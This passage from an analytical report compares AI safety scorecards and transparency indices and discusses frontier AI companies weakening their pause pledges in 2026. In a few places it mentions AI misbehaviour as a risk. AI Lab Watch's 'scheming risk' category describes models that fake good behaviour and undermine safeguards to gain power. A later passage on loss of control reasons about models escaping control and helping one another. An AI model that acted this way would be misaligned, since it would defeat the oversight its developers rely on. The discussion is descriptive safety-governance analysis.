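This gives even the first-placed company a target, which a ranking doesn't. Anthropic leads with 34%, but it could score 20 points higher by copying its rivals. Its biggest shortfall, 26 points, is in governance, the dimension where it has the highest score. The next table compares its marks on six governance criteria with the best mark on each.

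| Criterion | Anthropic | Best mark | Held by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Management committee for AI risk | 0% | 90% | G42 |
| Committee that advises management on risk | 10% | 90% | OpenAI |
| Board committee that oversees risk | 25% | 90% | OpenAI, Naver |
| Internal audit | 25% | 50% | Microsoft |
| People whose job is to challenge decisions | 25% | 50% | OpenAI, G42, NVIDIA |
| Named owners for each risk | 50% | 75% | Microsoft |

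Anthropic can't easily object that these commitments are unrealistic, since at least one other company has made each of them. Other companies could also copy Anthropic. It is the only company with a dedicated executive officer for the policy, and it scored 100% for specifying how often it will test its models.

The gap varies by dimension. In governance, the ceiling is 75% and the median is 20%. SaferAI suggests that the practices exist, often borrowed from banking or aviation, but that most companies haven't adopted them. In risk analysis and evaluation, the ceiling is only 39%. The problem there may be that nobody yet knows how to measure the risk of an AI-caused catastrophe, in which case copying existing practices won't help much.

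The 54% warrants some caution. On 16 of the 65 criteria, the highest mark went to a company other than Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. These smaller or less advanced developers may have found better practices, but they may also find it easy to promise precautions for dangerous models that they are unlikely to build soon. A practice that works at one company may also not work at another. In addition, SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third and set the best mark on several criteria, including outside audits and the management committee in the table above. SaferAI disclosed this, but it means that SaferAI helped write part of the standard it holds other companies to.

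The ceiling also depends on what companies currently promise, so it can drop. In an early version of its framework, OpenAI committed to having a team dedicated to finding new categories of risk. It has since removed that commitment, and no company now scores above 10% for looking for unknown risks, so a practice the industry has already shown to be possible adds almost nothing to the ceiling. A company that adopted every best practice would score 54%, the same as the ceiling, and would have nothing left to copy. Any further pressure to improve would have to come from the absolute scale.

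Several companies have written the opposite incentive into their frameworks. In version 2.2 of its framework, Anthropic reserved the right to lower its required safeguards if a competitor built an equally dangerous model without them, on the grounds that its own model would then add little risk. It promised that if it did so, it would acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to act. Meta will apply its strictest measures only to a model that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, so the same model might not qualify if a competitor had already released one like it. If one company relaxes its standards, the others may relax theirs without breaking any promise. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, argues that fixed thresholds could put careful companies at a disadvantage if their competitors go ahead with weaker safeguards. That is a reasonable worry, but comparison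 with competitors can lower a company's standards as well as raise them.

### How another list produced 82%

In 2023 the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence at the University of Cambridge scored companies on how well their published policies matched a list of good practices that the British government had drawn up for its AI safety summit at Bletchley Park. It gave Anthropic 82%. The government had asked the companies to respond to the list, so their answers followed it, whereas SaferAI applies its criteria to documents that companies wrote for their own purposes.

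The British list has nine practices, and about five have close counterparts in SaferAI's criteria.

| Practice on the British list | Nearest SaferAI criteria | Anthropic's SaferAI mark |
|---|---|---|
| Responsible capability scaling | Thresholds for dangerous abilities; policy on halting development | 50%; 50% |
| Model evaluations and red teaming | Testing for dangerous abilities | 64% |
| Model reporting and information sharing | Disclosure of test results | 77% |
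| Security controls, including for model weights | Security measures | 40% |
| Preventing and monitoring misuse | Safeguards on released models | 40% |
| Reporting structure for vulnerabilities | No close match | – |
| Labels for AI-generated material | No close match | – |
| Research on the risks of AI | No close match | – |
| Data input controls and audits | No close match | – |

SaferAI gave Anthropic an average of 54% on the five practices that have a counterpart in the British list. If it had graded only those practices, Anthropic might have scored about 20 points more than its 34%, but still 28 points less than the Leverhulme Centre gave it. The 20-point difference comes from the extra subjects that SaferAI includes. The 28-point difference comes from stricter marking, different evidence and two years of changes to the policy. This calculation is rough because the matches are approximate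 and the average gives each practice equal weight.

Anthropic does badly on most of the extra subjects. It scores below 10% on risk tolerance and at most 10% for looking for unknown risks. The British list covers acceptable risk and internal accountability only under capability scaling, one of its nine practices, while SaferAI gives governance alone a quarter of the total. However, Anthropic lost most of its missing points on the British list for controls on training data, which have no close match in SaferAI's criteria. The Leverhulme Centre thought Anthropic had misread the government's question as being about users' data, and so hadn't described how it audits its training data.

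The difference is even larger for Google DeepMind, which got 75% in 2023 without having published a policy on capability scaling. It lost points only on that part of the list, and it gained some for requiring its researchers to apply to a dedicated team before using data. Two years later, SaferAI gave it 20%, although the company had by then published a framework and revised it more than once. Someone who saw only the two percentages would conclude that Google DeepMind had become much less careful, when it had actually made more commitments.

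Both lists are defensible. The British one measured whether companies were following practices that people in the field thought sensible in 2023, and SaferAI measures how far companies are from the practices of industries where mistakes kill people. But a company can cite whichever score it prefers, and 82% sounds good to almost anyone. An absolute scale keeps readers from mistaking first place for a pass only if the grader has set the standard high enough.

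### What a framework score leaves out

SaferAI can't see whether companies do what they promise. It admits that it may underrate a careful company that writes little down and overrate one that makes detailed promises but ignores them. It defends the approach by arguing that companies should publish these commitments anyway, and that only independent audits could tell the two cases apart. It also concedes that public ratings may encourage companies to make strong promises mainly for their reputation. If so, scores could rise without anyone being safer, and the claim that ratings push companies to improve would hold only for their documents.

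SaferAI's rating also measures whether a company has committed to a process, not how good the process is. A company could get a high mark for defining clear thresholds for dangerous abilities, even if it set them so high that a dangerous model would fall below them. It could also get credit for promising an outside audit, even if the auditor it hired knew little about AI.

Jide Alaga, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung had proposed a way of grading that takes quality into account in 2024, in *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks*. They suggested seven criteria, each with a grade from A to F:

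- Credibility and robustness are about whether the framework would keep risk acceptable if the company followed it, and whether it would still do so as circumstances change.
- Feasibility, compliance and empowerment are about whether the company could carry it out, whether staff would follow it, and whether those responsible have the authority and resources they need.
- Transparency and external scrutiny are about whether outsiders can understand it and check it.

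The rubric covers more of what matters than SaferAI's checklist, but it needs more judgement. Credibility, for example, depends on how dangerous one thinks AI is, and experts disagree widely about that. The authors suggested surveys of experts, structured discussions in which experts revise their grades after seeing one another's reasons, and audits. An auditor with access to the company could judge compliance much better than a panel reading a policy. SaferAI's marks also involve judgement, such as whether a passage addresses a subject "partially" (25%) or "moderately" (50%), but each judgement is small and a reader can look up the quotation behind it.

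Whether a framework says "will" or "may" matters more now that frameworks have legal force in some places. Under California's SB 53, a large developer that breaks its own published framework risks a fine of up to $1 million per violation. SaferAI accepts that detailed promises create legal exposure and considers this part of their purpose. But a company choosing between the two words has to weigh that exposure against the gain in its score. On a criterion of average weight, going from 25% to 50% would add about 0.4 points to its total, and most readers wouldn't notice if it later lost them.

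## AI Lab Watch, a scorecard kept by one person

AI Lab Watch graded companies on what they did as well as what they promised in writing, and Stein-Perlman did all the grading. SaferAI covered only written promises and used four people to mark and check them. Stein-Perlman launched the site on 30 April 2024 without funding or an organisation behind him, though he credited Michael Keenan with building most of it. He had graded companies before, as one of nine people who wrote the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence's 2023 review, which gave Anthropic the top score of 82%. Anthropic also came first on AI Lab Watch in July 2025, with 27%.

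### Actions, weights and percentages

Stein-Perlman worries that future AI could cause an existential catastrophe. He started with a list of things companies should do to prevent one, then collected public information on whether each company was doing them. He redid the content from scratch for a relaunch on 26 May 2025. By 13 July, AI Lab Watch (2025) had seven categories.

| Category | Weight | What a company should do | Highest mark |
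|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | 27% | Find out whether its models have dangerous abilities, or how close they are | Anthropic, 44% |
| Scheming risk prevention | 21% | Prepare for models that fake good behaviour and undermine safeguards to gain power | Google DeepMind, 8% |
| Boosting safety research | 14% | Research extreme risks, publish the results and help outside researchers | Anthropic, 68% |
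| Misuse prevention | 12% | Prepare to stop users causing a catastrophe with models it runs on its own servers | Anthropic, 12% |
| Preparation for extreme security | 12% | Prepare to protect model weights and code from the most capable hackers in the world | Google DeepMind, 5% |
| Sharing information on risks | 8% | Tell others about incidents, risks and abilities | Anthropic, 35% |
| Planning | 6% | Plan for dangerous abilities arriving soon and safety proving hard | Google DeepMind, 26% |

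He weighted the categories, and the criteria within them, by how important they currently were for safety and how much they revealed about a company. A company's overall score is the weighted average of its category scores. Anthropic's 44% for risk assessment contributed 11.9 points to its total, its 68% for research contributed 9.5, and the other five categories together added about 6. A company that matched the best score given in each category would have scored only 29% overall.

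The next table gives three of the categories for all seven companies.

| Company | Risk assessment | Boosting safety research | Preparation for extreme security | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 44% | 68% | 3% | 27% |
| Google DeepMind | 29% | 56% | 5% | 21% |
| OpenAI | 32% | 37% | 0% | 17% |
| Meta | 1% | 28% | 0% | 5% |
| xAI | 1% | 0% | 0% | 3% |
| Microsoft | 1% | 15% | 0% | 3% |
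| DeepSeek | 0% | 8% | 0% | 1% |

Five of the seven companies scored zero on extreme security. The category is about holding off top-priority operations by the strongest state hackers, so a company with some security could still score zero. The zeros can also hide differences between companies. When the site launched, one commenter thought Google protected its assets better than OpenAI or Anthropic did, since it had far more experience. Stein-Perlman shared that impression but said he found it hard to capture the quality of security with objective criteria and public information.

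Security and scheming together make up a third of the total weight, and no company scored above 8% on either, so they lower every overall score but do little to separate the companies. The ranking comes mostly from risk assessment and research, and it doesn't depend much on Stein-Perlman's weights. If all seven categories counted equally, Anthropic would have 26%, Google DeepMind 20% and OpenAI 15%, and Meta and xAI would tie at about 4%.

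### What does 37% mean?

Stein-Perlman called the scores and weights "largely judgment calls" and wrote on the site that he endorsed "the words more than the numbers". He said in his post announcing the relaunch, *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety* (Stein-Perlman, 2025), that he didn't feel great about the numbers and mostly saw the site as a collection of information. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who works at Anthropic, asked why there were so many numbers, then, since the presentation seemed to him much more about scores than information. Stein-Perlman replied that the numbers were much better than nothing and conveyed a lot, and that he didn't know how to play them down without losing their value.

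Another reader, Anders Lindström, liked the breakdown of each company's position but thought it silly to give a score based on guesswork. When other readers disagreed, he asked what a score of 100%, 50% or 37% meant, and no one answered him in the thread's eight comments.

OpenAI scored 37% for safety research, meaning it earned 37% of the points available for the research actions on Stein-Perlman's list. This doesn't mean that OpenAI was 37% of the way to being safe, or that Anthropic, with 68%, was nearly twice as safe. A score of 100% would mean only that a company had done everything on the list, which Stein-Perlman said was not exhaustive. He also gave no pass mark, so a reader could see that 27% was low but not what score would have been enough.

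A user called habryka, who had helped design the site, defended the numbers as a way of finding the evidence. He wrote that readers would otherwise face a huge amount of prose, but the scores let them look for the categories where companies differ most or where a score is unusually high or low, and click through to the details. This is a good defence of the marks in the table's cells, but a weaker one of the overall score, which doesn't lead readers to any particular piece of evidence and is the number people are most likely to repeat.

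Readers had already pointed out in 2024 that ranking well is different from meeting a standard. One hoped people would use the site only to compare companies with one another, since the top-ranked company could still cause a catastrophe.

Another early critic objected that the first version seemed to penalise companies for releasing their model weights, which he didn't think was clearly bad at the time. A reader who had given feedback on the project before launch first thought the critic was wrong, then checked and agreed with him. Under one criterion, a company could release weights if it had said what test result would make it stop, but others required safeguards that only work if the weights stay private. Stein-Perlman accepted that this was a flaw but doubted that fixing it would change any company's score. Mistral made a similar complaint about the Future of Life Institute's index two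 years later. In the 2025 version of AI Lab Watch, the misuse category covered only models that companies offer through their own servers, and only once those models could enable a catastrophe.

The same critic thought that the first version was too preoccupied with AI escaping human control, and too "quirky" to generate social pressure.

### Attention, reactions and the end of the site

Stein-Perlman intended the scorecard partly to create pressure. He said in the launch discussion that his original goal had involved getting attention, but that he had realised weeks earlier that he wasn't on track to get it. He launched anyway, largely to find out whether to continue and what the site should be for. When a reader suggested a simpler version that people could share, Stein-Perlman thought it would take a lot of effort and expected someone else to make one soon. By the end of the year, SaferAI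 and the Future of Life Institute had both published ratings that the press covered.

Stein-Perlman reported few reactions from the companies. The clearest case involves OpenAI, whose safety framework promised a public scorecard showing each model's risk level in every category it tracked. When OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, it said only that no category was above "medium". Stein-Perlman recounted in *Zach Stein-Perlman's Shortform* that he criticised this repeatedly. OpenAI later published a full report on the model, with the scorecard and most of what he had wanted. He welcomed the report but did not claim to have caused it, and OpenAI had already promised the scorecard.

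Stein-Perlman also wrote a list of requests for Anthropic, which he considered the best of the frontier companies on safety and the most likely to listen to him. Someone who appears to work at Anthropic answered that they had shared it with colleagues but wouldn't reply point by point. He later decided that publishing the list had been a poor use of everyone's attention. At the other end of the ranking, he called xAI's August 2025 safety framework "dreadful" and reported a week later that xAI hadn't replied, according to Reletter's directory entry for the newsletter *AI Lab Watch*.

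The warmest response came from people who already shared his concerns. In *Akash's Shortform*, a thread on the same forum, Akash named him among the people who had openly criticised AI companies with little to gain from it. Stein-Perlman replied that he would rather call the work evaluation than criticism, and that senior people in AI safety had been overwhelmingly positive about the site.

It is hard to tell from this whether the scores themselves influenced any company. The reactions he recorded were to posts and requests, and because he rebuilt the scorecard from scratch, comparing its two versions can't show whether any company improved between them.

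The newsletter's last issue came out in September 2025 and covered companies' positions on regulation. Stein-Perlman's forum profile now lists the site as past work and his current work as research for longtermist philanthropy, meaning donations intended to improve the far future. He doesn't explain the change there. It could have been partly because the site had missed its first goal, or because two organisations with staff were by then doing something similar.

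### Checking one promise instead of ranking

A group can avoid the trouble with percentages by checking whether companies have kept a specific promise. Sixteen companies agreed in Seoul to publish safety frameworks by 10 February 2025. According to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit*, they also said they would not develop or deploy AI systems whose risks they couldn't sufficiently reduce.

The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog non-profit, found in its Seoul Commitment Tracker that ten of the sixteen companies, including Meta, xAI and Mistral, had not publicly fulfilled every part of the promise. It also gave the companies letter grades. Anthropic got the highest, a B-, and six companies got an F. Stein-Perlman had also ranked Anthropic first, and the tracker's maker, much like him, asked readers not to take the grades too seriously.

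*Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a page by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, comes closer to a format without ranking. An early version linked to the frameworks of eleven companies and named the signatories that hadn't published one, such as the Chinese developer 01.AI. The page gives no marks, so no company can boast of coming first. But it also lists a vague framework the same way as a detailed one, so it gives companies no reason to improve a framework once they have published it.

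Going beyond publication is harder than it looks. One sheet in the institute's Winter 2025 index, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Frontier AI Safety Commitments AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2025), describes in words how far each company had carried out its framework:

- Anthropic and xAI had "substantially implemented" theirs, according to their own survey answers.
- OpenAI was still implementing its framework.
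- For Google DeepMind and Meta, the extent of implementation was unclear.

xAI does as well as Anthropic and better than OpenAI on this sheet, although SaferAI gave xAI's framework 5% for risk treatment the same winter. A company can more easily say it has carried out a framework that requires little.

### Three rankings from one month

All three scorecards had current results in July 2025, so we can compare them without worrying much about changes the companies made in between. The table covers the five companies that appear in all three and ranks them only against each other.

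| Company | AI Lab Watch | AI Safety Index | SaferAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1st (27%) | 1st (C+) | 1st (35%) |
| OpenAI | 3rd (17%) | 2nd (C) | 2nd (33%) |
| Google DeepMind | 2nd (21%) | 3rd (C-) | 4th (20%) |
| Meta | 4th (5%) | 5th (D) | 3rd (22%) |
| xAI | 5th (3%) | 4th (D) | 5th (18%) |

Anthropic ranked first on all three scorecards. xAI came last of the five companies on AI Lab Watch and in SaferAI's ratings, but on the Future of Life Institute's index it scored slightly higher than Meta (1.23 to 1.06), although both got a D. Google DeepMind's and Meta's rankings varied the most between scorecards, by two places each. Stein-Perlman placed Google DeepMind ahead of OpenAI because its lead in research, planning and preventing scheming outweighed OpenAI's lead in sharing information and assessing risk. SaferAI graded only frameworks, so it gave no credit for research.

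Meta benefits from the same difference. Most of its 5% on AI Lab Watch came from research, and it scored zero in four categories. SaferAI put it only two points ahead of Google DeepMind, and regrading alone can move a company's SaferAI score by one point. The gaps between scores therefore matter more here than the rankings. SaferAI gave the two companies practically the same score, whereas Stein-Perlman gave Google DeepMind four times Meta's score. He also gave Anthropic nine times xAI's score, while SaferAI gave Anthropic about twice xAI's.

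The three graders' agreement on first place is weaker evidence than three independent verdicts would be, because the Future of Life Institute drew on the other two graders' work, at least in 2026. All three also rely largely on what companies choose to publish, which favours a company that publishes as much as Anthropic.

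## The Foundation Model Transparency Index

The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores companies on what they publish, which safety graders depend on. A foundation model is a large AI model that people can adapt to many uses, such as OpenAI's GPT-4. Researchers from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM) and elsewhere wrote in *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023) that they wanted developers to share more about how they build and release their models. Their work is relevant to the claim that scorecards put pressure on companies, because they scored six companies in all three editions and, in the second, recorded which facts companies made public for the first time in response.

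### A hundred yes-or-no questions

The researchers ask 100 questions, which they call indicators, about each company's flagship model. In the first two editions, 32 were about what goes into a model, such as data, human labour and computing power. Another 33 were about the model itself, including its size, abilities and risks, and 35 were about what happens after release.

Each question is worth one point, with no partial credit. One asks whether the company discloses the wages it pays the workers who prepare its training data. A company that discloses low wages scores higher on this question than one that pays well but doesn't disclose its wages.

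Two researchers score every answer separately and then settle their disagreements, which affected about 15% of answers in the first two editions and 11% in the third. Each company can contest its marks before publication. The scoring was lenient at first. Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues wrote in *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024) that they usually rounded a half-point up, and that a company could earn a point by stating explicitly that it didn't share the information.

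For the first edition, the researchers searched for public documents themselves. From the second edition on, they asked each company to write a report answering all 100 questions, which could include facts the company had never published. The researchers scored the reports, discussed the scores with the companies, and published the final versions once the companies had approved them.

| | October 2023 | May 2024 | December 2025 |
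|---|---|---|---|
| Companies scored | 10 | 14 | 13 |
| Companies that wrote their own report | None | 14 of 19 asked | 7 of 23 asked |
| Average score | 37 | 58 | 41 |
| Highest | Meta, 54 | BigCode, 85 | IBM, 95 |
| Lowest | Amazon, 12 | Adept, 33 | xAI and Midjourney, 14 |

The index has no pass mark, so commentators judged the scores by their own standards. In 2023, *Introducing The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), said that the highest scores "aren't worth crowing about", and Fortune reported that everyone had failed.

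### Why the average rose by 21 points

The index used the same questions and the same standard for awarding points in 2023 and 2024, so they can't explain the rise in scores. The change in which companies were scored explains little of it, because all eight companies scored in both years improved, by 19 points on average.

About two thirds of the rise came from new disclosures. The 14 companies released information on an average of 16.6 indicators that had not been public when the second edition began, which added an average of 14.2 points to their scores. Some of the other seven points may have come from facts that were already public in 2023 but that the researchers had missed. In the third edition, the researchers ran an AI agent alongside their own search for six companies, and it found relevant material they had overlooked on about 13 indicators per company. Not all of that material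 would have earned a point, but similar oversights probably made the 2023 average a little too low.

Some disclosures required very little of the companies. More of the new information was about data labour than any other subject, largely because several companies stated that they used no data labour. The average score on that subject rose from 17% to 50%, but without the three companies that said they used no outside data workers, it would have been 36%.

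Others had more substance. Six companies disclosed how much computing they had used for training, and four disclosed their energy use. Writer, an American company that sells AI to businesses, reported training its model on 1,024 chips for 74 days, using 812 megawatt-hours of electricity. But these were fairly small models. Writer's took 8.2 × 10^23 operations, less than a hundredth of the threshold in California's law on frontier developers.

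Companies disclosed much less on harder questions. Twelve of the 14 described their model's risks, but only five got the point for evaluating unintentional harm and four for evaluating deliberate misuse. The average score for giving outsiders access to training data fell from 20% to 7%. Companies told the researchers that they feared lawsuits or wanted to protect trade secrets. Some didn't have the information, and large companies needed lawyers, engineers, product managers and executives to agree before they could release anything.

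To see whether companies were responding to their earlier grade or to being asked for information, Bommasani and colleagues compared companies they had scored in 2023 with companies new to the index. The comparison was modeled on Raji and Buolamwini's research on face recognition. A year after an audit had named three companies whose systems worked much better for some demographic groups than for others, those companies had narrowed the gaps, while two companies outside the original audit still had large ones. If a poor grade in 2023 had similarly pushed AI companies to disclose more, the previously graded companies should have been well ahead of the new ones in 2024, but they were ahead by about one point.

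This suggests that the questionnaire had more effect than the earlier grade. The comparison isn't a clean test, though, because the newcomers also knew that their scores would be published, and because it includes only companies willing to take part. Cohere and Inflection, both graded in 2023, declined in 2024.

### Why it fell by 17

Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) announced the third edition of the index, in which the average score fell from 58 to 41. About half of that drop comes from four newly covered companies, Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI, which averaged 21.5. The nine companies that had also been in the 2024 edition averaged 49. The absence of BigCode and Aleph Alpha, two of the three highest scorers of 2024, would have lowered the average further.

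*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) also used a largely rewritten test. Of its 100 indicators, 55 were new, 36 were altered versions of old ones and nine stayed the same. Many of the changes made points harder to get. In 2024 a company got a point for clearly describing several things its model could do, even if the description was incomplete. In 2025 it had to list the abilities it had specifically trained the model for in the last stage of development. A few changes made points easier to get, such as requiring companies to name only their five largest sources of each kind of data.

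A company could therefore disclose exactly as much as before and get a lower score. Seven of the nine returning companies scored lower. Mistral lost 37 points, Meta 29 and OpenAI 14, and the other four lost fewer than ten. IBM and Writer scored higher. Mistral's fall is especially hard to interpret because the researchers scored a model with released weights in 2024 and one with private weights in 2025. Developers that release their weights have had higher average scores in every edition.

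The best evidence that companies behaved differently is that fewer took part. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), 74% of the companies the researchers contacted in 2024 agreed to write a report, compared with 30% in 2025. The researchers contacted more companies in 2025, which makes the comparison a little unfair, but all seven that agreed had also done so the year before. Microsoft declined, Stability AI didn't reply, and Anthropic and Mistral left the researchers to write their reports. One company that declined said it wasn't an AI developer, and another said its team was too busy.

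The seven companies that wrote reports averaged 54, and the six that didn't averaged 25. As with the Future of Life Institute's survey, it is hard to separate the effect of answering from the kind of company that answers. Anthropic got 46 without a report, more than Google, Amazon, OpenAI and Meta got with one. (The paper also gives Anthropic 43 and Meta 28 in one passage, but only 46 and 31 match its published average.)

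After seeing their first marks, companies that engaged with the researchers clarified, corrected or added to their disclosures on an average of 18.9 indicators, and their scores rose by an average of 9.7 points. The paper also credits the index with prompting some companies to describe how they protect their model weights from theft. Earlier research found that, by the end of 2024, 11 of the 16 companies that had promised the White House to protect their weights had published nothing about doing so. In the 2025 index, eight of the 13 companies had published enough to earn the point for this.

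### AI21 Labs and OpenAI

AI21 Labs is an Israeli start-up that sells its models to businesses. It and OpenAI appear in all three editions, and for each company the researchers scored the same model in 2023 and 2024.

| Company | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI21 Labs | 25 (Jurassic-2) | 75 (Jurassic-2) | 66 (Jamba 1.6) |
| OpenAI | 48 (GPT-4) | 49 (GPT-4) | 35 (o3) |

AI21 Labs tripled its score in about seven months without changing the model. About half of its 75 points came from information it had just made public, and it published its first model card for Jurassic-2 during the process. OpenAI gained one point. Its only new disclosure was that it had withdrawn a tool for detecting AI-written text because the tool wasn't accurate enough.

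In 2025 AI21 Labs was still more responsive than OpenAI. Its score rose by 19 points after it saw its first marks, more than any other company's. But it no longer disclosed its training compute, energy use or carbon emissions, which it had disclosed for Jurassic-2. OpenAI scored no points on the properties of its training data or on computing power.

One likely reason for the difference is who the companies sell to. The four that sell only to businesses averaged 68 in 2025, and the seven that also have a consumer app averaged 30. A business that builds a product on someone else's model takes on some of that model's risks, so it has reason to ask what data went into the model. In 2024 some developers told the researchers that they were taking part because customers had asked about their transparency. This fits the pressure claim, but the pressure seems to be weaker on companies with millions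 of individual users.

Wan and colleagues also noticed that the five members of the Frontier Model Forum in the index (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) had middling scores. They suggest that large companies want to avoid a very low rank but have little reason to aim for a high one. The scores fit this, although xAI, which also competes at the frontier, came joint last. If Wan and colleagues are right, a ranking raises low scores more than high ones.

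### Disclosure and safety

Writer scored 72 points overall and OpenAI scored 35, but OpenAI earned 60% of the points for disclosing risks and 80% of those for disclosing safeguards, while Writer earned 40% of each. Writer was far more open about what went into its model, and a reader choosing between the two companies on safety would learn little from their totals.

As with SaferAI's ratings, even the points for safety questions depend on what a company says about its precautions. Anthropic and Google got the point for describing how they protect their model weights, though in July 2025 AI Lab Watch had given them 3% and 5% for preparing to keep out the most capable hackers. Seven companies got the point for stating risk limits, regardless of where they had set them.

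The companies that disclosed the most in 2025 were not the ones building the most powerful models. IBM, which came first, put the cost of its Granite 3 8B model at about $10 million. Developers said the least about computing power for the models that outside estimates suggest took the most of it.

The researchers don't expect grading to be enough. Bommasani and colleagues warned in 2024 that companies can treat transparency as a game, or use it to deflect closer scrutiny. After the third edition, the researchers wrote that on many of the most opaque subjects they did not expect market forces to bring improvement, and they raised the possibility of regulation. The EU's AI Act already requires developers to publish a summary of their training data, with penalties from August 2026, so the law may explain any later improvement on that subject.

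## How the grades treated the withdrawn pause pledges of 2026

The pause pledges are a good test of whether grades hold companies to their word, because the pledges were published and graders can compare the old text with the new. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute listed among its main findings that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped their pledges, but only Anthropic and Meta had done so that year. OpenAI's weaker text dates from April 2025 and Google DeepMind's from September 2025, so both were already in force when the institute published its previous grades in December 2025.

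### What the four companies changed

The table sets the old texts beside the new ones, as the institute's grading sheets quote or describe them.

| Company | Earlier text | Later text |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | September 2023: pause training or delay release whenever its safety procedures fall behind its models | February 2026: delay "as needed", but only while it believes it has "a significant lead" |
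| OpenAI | 2023: release only models whose risk is "medium" or lower once safeguards are in place | April 2025: "halt further development" of a model at the Critical level until it has specified good enough safeguards, but possibly ask less of itself if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable ones |
| Google DeepMind | May 2024: "we would put on hold further deployment or development"; February 2025: its response "may involve" doing so | September 2025: no commitment |
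| Meta | July 2025: "Stop" at the Critical level and "Do not release" at the High level | April 2026: "Develop with Mitigations" and "Deploy with mitigations" |

Anthropic made its change on 24 February 2026 in version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which separates the safeguards it plans to provide whatever its rivals do from a stricter set it recommends for the whole industry. For a model that could do the work of a top AI research team, for example, Anthropic's own plans include keeping central logs of all critical development work and having AI search them for signs of trouble. It recommends that all developers of such a model make a strong case that even their most privileged staff, including the chief executive, couldn't use the model to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic wrote that it can't commit to following the industry recommendations unilaterally.

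Anthropic withdrew its pause pledge mainly because of what it saw as a collective action problem. The total risk depends on what every developer does. If a careful company stopped while others carried on, the companies with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic conceded that this hadn't happened yet but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

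Anthropic also gave practical reasons in its announcement. Its models now pass most of the quick tests for dangerous biological knowledge, so it can't show that the risk is low, but passing doesn't prove that the risk is high. A long laboratory trial it had supported to find out more gave ambiguous results. Governments had acted slowly. The strongest protection against state hackers is "currently not possible", according to the research institute RAND. Anthropic wrote that it could have kept the old structure by setting easy requirements for the higher levels, but that this would have defeated the purpose of the policy.

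The difficulty of testing is the weakest of these reasons for dropping a pause pledge. Anthropic says that when it couldn't tell whether a model had crossed a threshold, it added the safeguards anyway, at a reasonable cost. The uncertainty mainly hurt its efforts to persuade other companies and governments to act.

Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, read the new version as Anthropic "basically giving up on hard commitments". *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post on the Effective Altruism Forum, defends the change on the grounds that Anthropic had always been free to revise the policy and had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers made none. But according to *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), a brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), the 2023 policy let Anthropic loosen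 its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless rival being about to cause a global catastrophe, and only after consulting governments.

OpenAI's old and new texts can't be compared exactly, because the old one is about releasing models and the new one is mostly about developing them. OpenAI replaced a fixed ceiling on the remaining risk with a requirement that safeguards "sufficiently minimize" it. An internal group judges whether the safeguards meet that requirement. OpenAI's leaders can reject the group's advice, but a committee of the board can overrule them. OpenAI justifies the clause about rivals by saying that a careless release elsewhere would raise the risk for everyone and limit how much its own safeguards could achieve.

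Google DeepMind weakened its pause pledge from "would" to "may" and then dropped it, all within 16 months. It didn't present this as a response to rivals, but it wrote in the September 2025 version of its framework that some safeguards are of much less use to society unless every relevant company adopts them. In its sheet on Meta, the institute describes "Stop" as the only hard halt in Meta's previous framework but gives no reason for its removal.

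### Restraint that depends on rivals

Williams and colleagues found that at least six of the thirteen companies with safety frameworks (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon) explicitly or implicitly compared their risks with those of competitors' models. Such comparisons measure marginal risk, the risk a model adds to a baseline, rather than absolute risk, the total. Marginal risk is useful when the baseline is something like a world without AI models, but if the baseline is a rival's product, a company can lower its safeguards whenever the rival's are worse. Williams and colleagues point out that an airline would struggle to convince a regulator that it could cut its safety measures because a competitor had killed more passengers.

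To use such a clause properly, a company would have to establish that a rival's model is as dangerous as its own, that the rival's safeguards are weaker, and that lowering its own safeguards would add little to the total risk. GovAI's researchers doubt that a company can reliably establish any of this. Developers struggle to assess even their own models, they keep some safeguards secret, and a company under commercial pressure has a motive to judge its rival's safeguards weak.

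Whether the total risk stays the same also depends on the kind of risk:

- For deliberate misuse, it stays the same only if attackers know about the weaker model, can switch to it easily and gain nothing from using two models together. GovAI's researchers think the last condition is unlikely to hold.
- For accidents, such as a chatbot giving harmful medical advice, risk grows with the number of people using poorly protected models.
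- For a loss of control, each new model is another chance of disaster. If one model carries a 1% chance of escaping control, two carry almost 2%, and more if escaped models help one another.

Standards could fall even if the comparisons were accurate. One careless company could trigger several others' clauses at once, or each company could accept a small increase in risk and the increases could add up. If six companies in turn each raised the total risk by 5%, it would end up about a third higher, although no single increase looked serious. OpenAI tried to limit this by promising to acknowledge any reduction in its safeguards publicly and to keep them stronger than the rival's.

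The GovAI brief appeared in October 2025, four months before Anthropic extended the comparison from safeguards to pausing. If every developer adopted Anthropic's new wording, it would bind at most one of them, because only one company can have a significant lead over all the others. In a close race it would bind none. Anthropic also made commitments that apply when it can be confident that other developers are following its industry recommendations, but it would need a way to check whether they are.

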